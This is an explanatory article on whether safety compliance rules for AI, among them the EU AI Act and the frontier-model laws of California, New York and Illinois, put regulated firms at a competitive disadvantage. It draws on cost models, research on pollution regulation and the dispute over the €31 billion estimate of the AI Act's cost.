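# Do AI safety compliance costs create competitive gaps? The evidence

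## The claim, the rules and the costs

AI safety compliance costs are what a company spends, or gives up, to meet legal requirements on the safety of its AI systems. These requirements range from written documentation and tests before release to accident reports and outside audits. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules, and companies, trade associations and some officials have warned that firms subject to them will fall behind rivals that are not. A competitive gap here means a lasting difference in market share, entry of new firms, investment, location or product capability that is caused by the rule itself. A high compliance cost does not prove a gap, because a large firm can pay a great deal without falling behind if its rivals pay the same. A much smaller cost may be enough to keep a start-up out of a market.

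### Who is supposed to fall behind whom

People make the claim about three different pairs of firms. Some compare small firms with large ones, because a company with ten employees must write much the same technical file as a company with ten thousand but has fewer sales to pay for it. Others expect firms in a regulated market such as the EU to lose ground to firms in the United States or China. Still others compare careful developers with careless ones, reasoning that a company that spends three months testing a model gives a less careful rival a three-month head start.

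Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that excessive regulatory burden "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". That statement describes a possible effect without estimating its size. He also argued that accumulating rules raise compliance costs and create barriers to entry, an argument that applies more to small firms. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, presents his view alongside that of Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who say the EU's AI Act sets "guardrails, not barriers". They expect legal clarity and public trust to make firms more confident about using AI. The two sides could agree on the cost of compliance and still disagree about whether it creates a competitive gap, because Väyrynen and colleagues expect benefits that would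 offset the cost.

Unlike the other two gaps, the gap between careful and careless developers can open without any rule, because a developer that chooses to test thoroughly already pays for it. A rule that binds everyone may narrow this gap by making careless rivals pay too, if they obey it. New York's legislators reasoned along these lines in the findings that open the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. They noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers disclose enough, and concluded that disclosure should be mandatory.

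The claim has already shaped law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before release. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's account, attributes the veto to fears for the state's competitiveness in AI.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on staggered dates. It sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices in the top tier that the law bans, such as social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied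 since 2 December 2026. The Act adds no duties for the lowest tier, which covers most AI systems. In the tier above it, providers mainly have to be open with users, for instance by marking AI-generated content.

Most of the argument about cost concerns the remaining tier, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating borrowers (Annex III of the Act), or because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (Annex I). Before selling a high-risk system, providers must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, arrange for human oversight, and test its accuracy and security. They must also run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, and pass a conformity assessment, which checks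 that the product meets the legal requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself. In other cases, it is done by a notified body, an outside organisation that a state has designated.

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those that OpenAI, Google and Mistral build, and has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026,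 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators call the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were late, and this had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management systems.

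The amendment also lightened some duties. Small and medium-sized firms, and the "small mid-caps" just above them, may use a simplified documentation form. All small and medium-sized firms may also use the simplified quality management system, which was previously limited to the smallest firms. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The postponement therefore shows that legislators took the burden seriously, but they did not base it on any measured loss of market position. Other critics thought the amendment did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and the Act itself overregulation.

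### State laws in the United States

Three American states regulate developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. California came first. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for new models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. It omits the shutdown mechanism and fixed testing regime of SB 1047.

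New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after objecting that the draft was too broad and vague, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must review their framework every year, send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They also share the cost of the office that supervises them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest firm that counts as large.

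Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Whistleblower and disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027. The duties to maintain a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Clark Hill says auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and developers must post a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

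Because of the revenue threshold, the state laws place their heaviest duties on companies that already lead the market, so they are unlikely to create a gap that favours large firms over small ones. The EU's high-risk duties have no such threshold, and a five-person start-up that sells hiring software will have to meet them, subject to the concessions for small firms. Geography is also less clear-cut than the claim about places suggests, because the AI Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters, and the RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York.

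### What a firm pays for

Eight items make up most of the bill.

| Cost | What the money or time goes on | When it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Staff time for a self-check, or a notified body's fees | Before the first sale, and again after a substantial change |
| Quality management system | Procedures for design, testing and records | Mostly at the start, then yearly upkeep |
| Documentation | Technical files, safety frameworks, transparency reports | With each product or model, plus reviews |
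| Red-teaming | Testers and computing time | With each major model |
| Outside evaluation | Auditors and specialist testing firms | Yearly for large developers in Illinois from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring, and staff who can file within days or hours | Continuously |
| Legal advice | Working out which rules apply and where they overlap | Mostly before a rule starts |
| Delay | Sales and user feedback that the firm forgoes while a product waits | With each release |

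Delay is the hardest cost to estimate, and the laws differ in how much they cause. A high-risk product in the EU cannot go on sale before its conformity assessment, so a shortage of notified bodies would make companies wait. New York allows developers to publish the transparency report on the same day they release the model.

One-off and recurring costs need to be treated separately because adding them together misleads. Suppose a firm spends €100,000 to set up a quality management system and €30,000 a year to run it. It spends €130,000 in the first year but an average of €50,000 a year over the first five, so critics and defenders of the rules can quote very different figures for the same firm.

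The difference between total and incremental cost is larger and more often overlooked. Incremental cost is what the firm spends only because of the rule. If a maker of hospital software spends €200,000 a year on testing and documentation, and its customers would insist on €150,000 of that anyway, the AI Act costs it €50,000 a year. Only that €50,000 can put it at a disadvantage to an unregulated rival, because a rival selling to the same hospitals has to spend the other €150,000 too.

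For the largest developers, much of the total compliance cost is probably not incremental. They already published safety frameworks before any state required it. Under the RAISE Act, a developer can meet the transparency duty by putting the required information in its system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so complying with the second state's law takes little extra writing. In the EU, a firm may build the AI Act's requirements into a quality management system it already runs under other product law.

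However, two things add to the incremental burden. The Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so more of its cost will be new. A law also removes a developer's freedom to drop a safety practice. A developer that dropped a voluntary practice under commercial pressure used to risk only embarrassment, but in New York it will risk a penalty for breaking its own published framework. That loss of freedom is a burden even in years when spending does not change, though it will not appear in the developer's accounts.

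### How researchers measure the costs and the gap

To build a standard cost model, an analyst lists the tasks that a rule creates, guesses or asks how long each one takes, and multiplies the hours by the hourly wage, the number of times a year the task is done and the number of firms. If a file takes 40 hours to update once a year, at €50 an hour, for 1,000 firms, the yearly cost is €2 million. Governments use the method because it can produce a figure before a rule exists. But the result depends heavily on the estimated hours, and the Commission has since conceded that several costs in its original impact assessment of the AI Act could be higher than it had estimated. The model also usually leaves out delays, abandoned products and any effect on rivals, so it can estimate a compliance cost but cannot show a competitive gap.

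Researchers can survey firms about what they spent, what they expect to spend, or whether they have postponed a product because of a rule. This can reveal effects that a task list misses, such as a launch that never happened. The answers can be biased because firms with a grievance are more likely to reply, firms that closed cannot reply, and respondents know that their answers may influence the law. The Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025, a consultation rather than a survey, illustrates the problem. Business representatives wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for a delay. Careful researchers draw the sample at random, ask for spending figures from firms' accounts, and put the same questions to firms outside the rule. Without that comparison, they cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of a bad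 year.

A difference-in-differences study looks at what happened. The researcher takes a group that came under a rule and a similar group that did not, and compares how much each changed over the same period:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

If the number of new AI firms fell from 100 to 90 a year in the regulated country and rose from 100 to 105 in the other, the estimate is −10 − 5, or 15 fewer new firms a year. Of the three methods, only this one is designed to measure a competitive gap directly, and economists have used it to study the GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2018. It assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Nobody can check that directly, although similar trends in earlier years make it more believable. The estimate is also wrong if the rule affects the comparison group, as happens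 when American firms adopt EU rules for all their customers, or if firms change their behaviour before the rule takes effect.

No study can yet compare firms before and after the EU's high-risk duties take effect, because in December 2026 those duties are still a year away for hiring and credit software and twenty months away for medical devices. Any figure for their cost is a forecast or a record of preparations. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied for only sixteen months, and California's SB 53 for only eleven. They cover a small number of companies, and most leading developers sell in both places, which leaves few unaffected firms for comparison. Even after December 2027, the first results will be slow to arrive. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system already on the EU market before its starting date may stay on sale without new certification as long as its design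 does not change significantly (systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030). This gives firms a reason to launch early, so a study that compared launches just before and just after the date would count some of that rush as harm from the rule.

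## When a compliance cost becomes a competitive gap in economic theory

Long before anyone can measure a competitive gap, economists can work out where one could appear. A compliance cost opens a gap only if four conditions all hold:

1. The cost is incremental.
2. Rivals do not bear it equally.
3. The firm cannot pass it on to customers or offset it with gains such as trust or easier sales.
4. An outcome such as market share or location moves as a result.

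Most of what economists know about these conditions comes from pollution rules, which they have studied since the 1970s. Even the incremental part of a cost was hard to isolate. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that American spending figures relied on managers' guesses about what they would have spent without regulation. Firms might have controlled some pollution anyway, to avoid lawsuits or stay on good terms with their neighbours. New machinery often both cut emissions and improved the product, so its cost could not be cleanly divided between the two. A red-team exercise that finds both a dangerous behaviour and an ordinary bug presents the same problem.

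Whether a firm can pass a cost on to customers depends largely on whether its rivals face the same cost. Suppose a rule adds €300 a year to the cost of serving each customer. If every seller faces it, all of them can raise prices by roughly that much. A seller with exempt rivals must absorb the €300 or lose customers. Regulation can even benefit some firms. Jaffe and colleagues noted that if large firms comply more cheaply than small ones, weaker competition may let the large firms raise prices by more than their own compliance costs. They also suggested that Chrysler may have gained on General Motors and Ford from the American fuel-economy standards of 1975, because it already sold smaller cars.

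A gap can also exist where the recorded cost is zero. Jaffe and colleagues observed that typical estimates count no compliance cost when a company closes a plant because the required equipment is too expensive. The same goes for an AI product that a company cancels because of a rule.

### Fixed costs and firm size

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, write that competitiveness is not an issue between two firms that face identical regulation. That is right when the cost grows in step with sales. It is wrong for a fixed cost such as that of writing a technical file. With a fixed cost F and yearly revenue R, the burden on a firm is

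burden = F / R

and the gap between two firms that both pay is

gap = F × (1/R1 − 1/R2)

An illustrative F of €300,000 in one year equals 15 percent of revenue for a firm that sells €2 million a year, 0.6 percent for one that sells €50 million, and 0.003 percent for one that sells €10 billion. The gap is 14.4 percentage points between the first two firms and about 0.6 between the last two. A fixed cost therefore mainly burdens new and very small firms, and it puts a medium-sized company at little disadvantage to a very large one.

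The result depends on F being the same for every firm. A company with forty high-risk products writes more files than a company with one, and if F rose in proportion to revenue, the gap would disappear. Concessions for small firms also narrow the gap. If the EU's simplified forms cut the smallest firm's cost to €100,000, its burden would fall from 15 to 5 percent.

A large enough compliance cost changes who enters the market. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a study of American cement makers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The new certification and testing requirements added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a plant but did not change the cost of producing another tonne. Existing producers could continue much as before, while newcomers had to pay the added cost before entering. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a mathematical model of competition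 among AI developers, gives a similar result. In the model, a fixed cost common to all developers does not affect the choices of those already in the market unless it is large enough to change who takes part. Economists have looked for this kind of effect in market concentration after the GDPR.

### When delay costs more than paperwork

Now suppose that the firm must also wait some months before it can sell. Assume, again for illustration, that the delayed product brings in all of the firm's revenue, that 70 percent of revenue is left after running costs such as computing, and that the missed sales never come back. A delay of d months then costs

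0.7 × R × d / 12

and it outweighs F once d is greater than 12F / 0.7R.

| Yearly revenue | F as a share of revenue | Delay that costs as much as F | Cost of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 15% | 2.6 months | €350,000 |
| €50 million | 0.6% | 3 days | €8.75 million |
| €10 billion | 0.003% | 23 minutes | €1.75 billion |

Paperwork and a three-month wait cost the smallest firm about the same, while the wait makes up nearly the whole cost for the other two. A large company usually has revenue from other products, so its R should be replaced with the revenue of the delayed product alone. Even then, a delay of a few weeks would cost more than €300,000 for any major product.

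A three-month delay costs each of the three firms 17.5 percent of its revenue. Delay opens a gap only when one competitor waits longer than another, for instance because one needs a notified body and the other may check its own product. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on sale creates such a difference. American air-pollution law may have had a similar effect. According to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, one study found that plants in strictly regulated counties were less likely to close than plants elsewhere, possibly because strict rules for new plants shielded the old ones from competition.

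The estimated loss depends a good deal on the assumption that missed sales never come back. If customers wait, the firm loses little beyond interest, provided it has enough cash to last, but if they sign a three-year contract with a faster rival, it loses far more than the amount in the table.

### Rules on selling, developing and size

Most pollution rules apply where the factory stands, so a cement maker can escape them by building its next plant abroad and still ship cement back. The EU's AI Act instead bases sellers' duties on where they sell. A Paris start-up that moves to Texas and goes on selling hiring software in France has the same duties as before. It can escape them only by giving up its European customers, which American firms can also do.

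A company could avoid a rule based on where a model is developed, such as a licence requirement for training large models in a given country. It could train the model abroad and still sell it in that country. Warnings about relocation make most sense for this kind of rule.

Even so, a place-of-sale rule does not put European and American start-ups on an equal footing, because most young firms sell at home first. On the illustrative figures, a European start-up with €2 million of sales, all in the EU, pays €300,000, or 15 percent of its revenue. An American start-up of the same size can sell at home, pay nothing, and enter Europe when its revenue has reached €50 million and the same €300,000 is 0.6 percent. Both firms then face the same cost in the EU, but the American firm has had years to grow without it. How much this matters depends on how many European firms start at home, and on whether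 American customers or states demand similar paperwork.

The Act, reproduced in the ETO AGORA archive, also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems. A bank in Frankfurt therefore has duties for its credit-scoring software that a bank lending only to Americans does not. The two banks hardly compete for the same borrowers, so the difference should have little effect on competition between them.

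Rules that depend on a developer's size shift the heaviest fixed-cost burden, relative to revenue, from the smallest developers to those just above the threshold. If California's law cost each large developer an illustrative $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue at the $500 million threshold and 0.05 percent at $10 billion. Rivals below the threshold would pay much less. A firm might in principle hold its revenue just below the threshold, but it would have to give up a lot of growth to save $5 million.

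### The Brussels effect and its limits

The gap between European and foreign firms would shrink if foreign firms followed EU rules at home too. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this tendency the Brussels effect. According to the Network Law Review, lawyers now use the phrase loosely for almost any EU influence on other countries' laws. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes between EU law applying to foreign sellers, foreign parliaments copying EU law, and companies voluntarily adopting EU standards, the last of which is Bradford's own idea.

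A company will apply the EU standard everywhere when running a separate European version would cost more than extending compliance to the rest of the world. Technical documentation is easy to extend because a file written once costs almost nothing to reuse. But the cost of a requirement that a person review every decision rises with each customer, so a company has good reason to confine that review to Europe. Software is also easier to split into regional versions than a car engine or a chemical.

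*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Brussels Times, gives evidence on both sides. Some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. But a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies found that nearly half of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026) reported that nearly half of the companies citing the Act had no legal obligation to follow it. A foreign headquarters does not establish this, because the Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. Citing a law in a company report also does not mean that the company bears its cost in every market.

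Foreign parliaments could also close the gap by passing similar laws, because rivals would then face compliance costs at home too. Few have done so yet, which CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* attributes partly to the Act's complexity. It quotes Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin on the "patchwork effect" of combining product audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one law.

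Where the Brussels effect does work, it may help large companies most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a global firm that complies with the strictest regime and then lobbies other governments to match it. Once they do, the firm's compliance spending becomes an entry barrier for competitors. European firms would lose less ground to foreign ones, but small firms everywhere would face the fixed cost of compliance.

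### Who pays in an AI supply chain

Many AI products combine one company's general-purpose model with another company's application. For example, Harvey, which sells legal assistants to law firms, adapts OpenAI's models with its own legal data. The AI Act gives each company its own duties, but the company that owes a duty may not be the one that pays for it.

Suppose a model maker spends €3 million a year on evaluations and recovers it through usage fees from 1,000 business customers. The average customer pays €3,000, and small ones pay less because they use the model less. If each customer instead had to run comparable tests itself for €100,000, the total would be €100 million and the burden would be heaviest for the smallest. Placing the duty on the model maker can therefore replace a fixed cost for many small firms with one that grows with use, which removes much of the disadvantage of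 being small.

This works less well for a customer that cannot easily change supplier, because the model maker can then charge more than the duty costs. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a model in which switching costs also weaken customers' pressure on a vendor to reduce risks, so a locked-in customer might pay for safety work and still get too little of it.

The way a company releases its model also shifts costs. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a game between a general model maker and a specialist firm, in which a regulator sets a threshold for what counts as open and a penalty for falling short. When the model is more open, the specialist has to host it and pay the running costs, while the model maker pays more to produce it and less to operate it. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*,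 studied one model provider and two competing firms that build on its model. When computing became cheaper, the provider's profits rose but the downstream firms' profits could fall. The paper is about competition policy and subsidies and gives no estimate for safety duties, but its results suggest that a cost or saving may not stay with the company where it first arises.

### Pollution havens and the Porter hypothesis

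Economists have two rival predictions for what happens when one country regulates more strictly than its neighbours. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict rules raise costs, and over time production moves to places with lax ones. According to the Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), strict rules push firms to innovate. The weak version predicts only some innovation, while the strong version predicts that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying, so regulated firms end up ahead.

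The strong version puzzles economists because it seems to require that firms overlook profitable improvements until a regulator forces them to look. Jaffe and colleagues added that even if managers do miss such improvements, regulators are unlikely to know better where to find them. One reply is that firms may hold back even when their managers are careful, because each would rather let a competitor try a new technology first and learn from its mistakes. A rule that makes them all adopt it can then leave the industry better off.

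About thirty years of research on pollution rules has not clearly shown whether they help or hurt competitiveness. Jaffe and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found little evidence of large harm. The estimated effects on exports and plant location were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to the choice of model. The review found just as little evidence that regulation made firms more competitive.

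Dechezleprêtre and Sato, with better data, reached much the same view in 2017. One study they cite covered 42 countries and found that when the energy-price gap between two trading partners widened by 10 percent, imports rose by 0.2 percent. Effects were much larger over short distances, perhaps because neighbouring areas differ little in other ways. In New York State, counties under strict air-quality rules attracted nearly 63 percent fewer relocating plants than other counties. The results for foreign investment were mixed. Polluting plants in strictly regulated American counties lost 4.8 percent of their productivity, nearly all of it in the first year.

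The evidence on innovation mostly supports the weak Porter hypothesis. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report one estimate that companies in the EU's carbon market increased their low-carbon innovation by 30 percent relative to a control group. However, they found no empirical support for the idea that such innovation makes regulated firms more competitive overall. Later work has not settled the matter. Cohen and Tubb (2018) pooled over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, which varied widely in both sign and significance.

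An average gain can also hide losses at individual firms. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, studied a Chinese rule from the late 1990s and found that productivity rose by 5 percent among regulated firms in the less polluting industries. Part of the gain came from firms upgrading their technology, and part from firms closing. The owners of the closed firms could fairly call this a competitive gap, even if a government could fairly call it a success.

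The small average effect of environmental rules does not carry straight over to AI. Jaffe and colleagues explained it partly by the low cost of compliance, about 2 percent of production costs across American industry, and the illustrative start-up faces a much higher share. The studies reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and Sato also found effects that were hard to detect in capital-intensive industries and stronger in industries that could relocate easily. A software firm that rents its computing power can move more easily than a steelworks, but a rule that applies wherever the product is sold removes most of the incentive to move.

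The evidence from environmental regulation is weakest on delay. Jaffe and colleagues warned that only two of the studies they reviewed accounted for differences in regulatory climate, such as slow permits and litigation. If waiting was the main obstacle for firms, research based on spending figures would have missed it.

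## Estimated costs for high-risk AI products

Most of the figures that companies and officials quote for the cost of the EU's high-risk rules go back to a single source, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, wrote it for the European Commission. They finished it in April 2021, the same month the Commission published its draft of the AI Act. They had no final law to work from, so they estimated the cost of five requirements that the Commission had outlined in a 2020 policy paper.

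### A standard cost model for a €170,000 system

The estimate is for a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The researchers chose this figure rather than averaging online price guides for custom systems, which ranged from about €5,000 to €250,000. For each requirement, they listed the tasks, took the minutes per task from standard tables used by the German government, and priced the time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

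| Requirement | Yearly cost | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 86 hours of work |
| Records | €4,390 | 37 hours, plus a twentieth of a full-time post |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 113 hours |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | A tenth of a data scientist's time |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Outside security testing, a twentieth of a data scientist's time |
| Total | €29,277 | 17 percent of development cost |

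About 343 hours of work account for €10,977 of the total, and extra staff and purchases account for the rest. The labour figure assumes €32 an hour, which experts at the team's workshop called too low for AI specialists. The total excludes outside legal advice, which many companies said they would need for every requirement, at rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. It also excludes the cost of waiting to sell the product, which the researchers acknowledged as major.

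The 17 percent figure applies to a firm that does none of this work already, so Renda and colleagues estimated how much of it firms would do anyway. They ranked industries by how intensively they use data and assumed that the best-prepared industry would avoid half the cost and that the others would catch up over time. Under these assumptions, the average cost in 2025 is 36 percent lower, at €18,629 per system. Adjusting downward makes sense because only the additional cost matters for competition, but the size of the adjustment depends on the researchers' choice of one half.

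A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units in this model, so its compliance cost is twice as high. This makes the result easy to scale up to a whole economy, but it leaves out the fixed costs that put small firms at a disadvantage, so the 17 percent figure cannot show whether small firms fall behind large ones. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, objected to this proportional method and instead modelled the total cost for one small or medium-sized AI provider with revenue of €23.2 million.

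### Certification and the quality management system

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of two ways of having an outside body check a product. In the first, a notified body examines a single system. They allowed 150 hours for the paperwork, based on the time it takes to prepare the file for a laptop, and about 50 hours of the notified body's time at €300 to €400 an hour. The total was €23,000, or €16,800 if the product already had to pass another safety check. People in the medical device industry doubted that firms could use this route, because notified bodies seldom if ever examine software that way.

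In the second route, the notified body audits the firm's whole quality management system and reviews the product's file. The cost figures for this route came from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company of 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought his figures were the most realistic.

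Setting up a quality management system, including staff training, documentation and the audit, cost between €117,450 and €230,000. An information security system and its audit added €62,550, and the product's own file and review added €13,000 to €37,500. The one-off total was €193,000 to €330,050. About €100,000 of the upper figure covers information security and the product's file and review, though people often quote the whole amount as the price of a quality management system.

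Running the quality system would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. A company without a quality system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year. One that already had a system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 up front. The researchers also added the €71,400 a year for that company, even though they wrote that the employee's work would be indistinguishable from its normal business.

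These figures include the cost of an outside audit, which the Act as passed does not require for most Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit. Without the outside audits and reviews, the same company's first-year cost falls by €77,100–€114,150, to €187,300–€287,300.

Unlike the 17 percent, this part of the study does allow for firm size. Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed, along with all the running costs, and let the rest rise with the number of employees:

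cost = fixed part + variable part × employees / 100

The estimated first-year compliance cost for a company of 50 people without a quality system is €216,000 to €319,000. The same formula gives about €177,000 to €252,000 for a company of ten, which is roughly four-fifths as much for a fifth of the staff. If the smaller company had annual sales of €2 million, compliance would take 9 to 13 percent of its revenue in the first year and 3.6 percent afterwards.

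### How 17 percent became €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry American think tank, published a much larger estimate of €31 billion over five years. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his report, Mueller wrote that the law would also cut AI investment by almost 20 percent and could cost a small business €400,000. The total excluded harms he considered unquantifiable. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists these as deterred investment in start-ups, slower digitisation and a brain drain of entrepreneurs.

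The €31 billion can be rebuilt from the 2021 study:

1. Renda and colleagues used two forecasts of AI spending. In the faster-growing one, European spending rises from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, which makes €182 billion over the five years.
2. Seventeen percent of €182 billion is about €31 billion.

This calculation treats every AI system in Europe as high-risk and assumes that no firm already does any of the required work. Renda and colleagues had adjusted for both. Excluding work that firms would do anyway brings the five-year total to €24.2 billion, and counting only the 10 percent of AI that they assumed to be high-risk brings it down to €2.4 billion. Under their slower-growth forecast, the total is about €1 billion. These totals exclude conformity assessment, which would add about €2 billion over the five years under the faster forecast.

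The €400,000 figure has a clearer source, because the study gives €401,450 as the upper first-year cost for a company of 100 employees with no quality system. Mueller calculated that this would take about 40 percent of profits at a business with €10 million in turnover, implying a €1 million profit. Tech Monitor reported that he meant companies of up to 50 employees, but the study's upper figure for a firm of 50 is €319,000, about a fifth lower. The 40 percent applies only to the first year, and from the second year the €71,400 running cost would take about 7 percent of the same profit.

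In September 2021, CEPS published a correction, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. CEPS called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration, objecting that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems and that most firms already do some of the required work. It was less careful about the €400,000 figure. It said Mueller had probably added the set-up and running costs together, even though the study itself had already done so for the larger firm.

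Mueller's forecast that investment would fall by almost 20 percent is closer to a claim about a competitive gap, but the 2021 study provides no evidence for it. Renda and colleagues noted that businesses would respond to the rules, perhaps by avoiding high-risk products, but did not estimate how strongly.

### How many systems, and who already has a quality system

The Commission raised much the same objections as CEPS, and Mueller answered them in Tech Monitor. He called the 10 percent share arbitrary, arguing that the industries the draft law listed as high-risk produced up to 35 percent of Europe's economic output and that regulators could lengthen the list later. CEPS had also replied to the argument about industries, pointing out that the law covers particular uses. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides who is admitted, but not every AI tool in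 a school.

CEPS makes the stronger argument, because a sector's output is a poor guide to how many of its AI systems fall under the law. But even the 35 percent share does not support the original figure. Applying that share to the €31 billion gives about €11 billion, or about €8.5 billion after allowing for work that firms already do.

The 10 percent share was itself a guess. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent, and that range alone would put the five-year total anywhere from €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion. The draft's definition of AI added to the uncertainty. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that the definition was so broad that it would cover many kinds of software.

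The other disagreement was about the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff said they had left it out of the official impact assessment because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, and including the cost would be "misleading". ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Mueller had included it. He thought the Commission's assumption supported his case, because the rule favours established firms if they have quality systems and new firms do not.

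Mueller's argument is stronger on this point. A maker of medical devices or lifts usually has a quality system because product safety law or its customers demand one, but a start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants may have no reason to build one. Renda and colleagues also expected small firms to be less likely to have a quality system, and warned that the upfront cost could be a barrier to entry. Neither Mueller nor the Commission reported how many AI firms had one.

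Mueller also argued that if companies already did the work, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. Both can be right if most firms are careful and a few are not. The average cost would then be low, and most of the total would fall on the careless firms.

Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, examined the Commission's analysis from the point of view of a single organisation. They found that the Commission had left out some of the cost categories in the study it had paid for, and that the Center had missed this. The omission helps explain why the official cost per system, around €10,000, is so close to the study's €10,977 for labour alone. The Commission's separate €3,000 to €7,500 for verification matches Cobbaert's range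 for a notified body's review of one product's file, but it excludes the quality system audit, which costs €32,550 or more. Mueller's later commentary, *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR*, cited a technical analysis that found the official figures also left out consultants, internal compliance work and audits.

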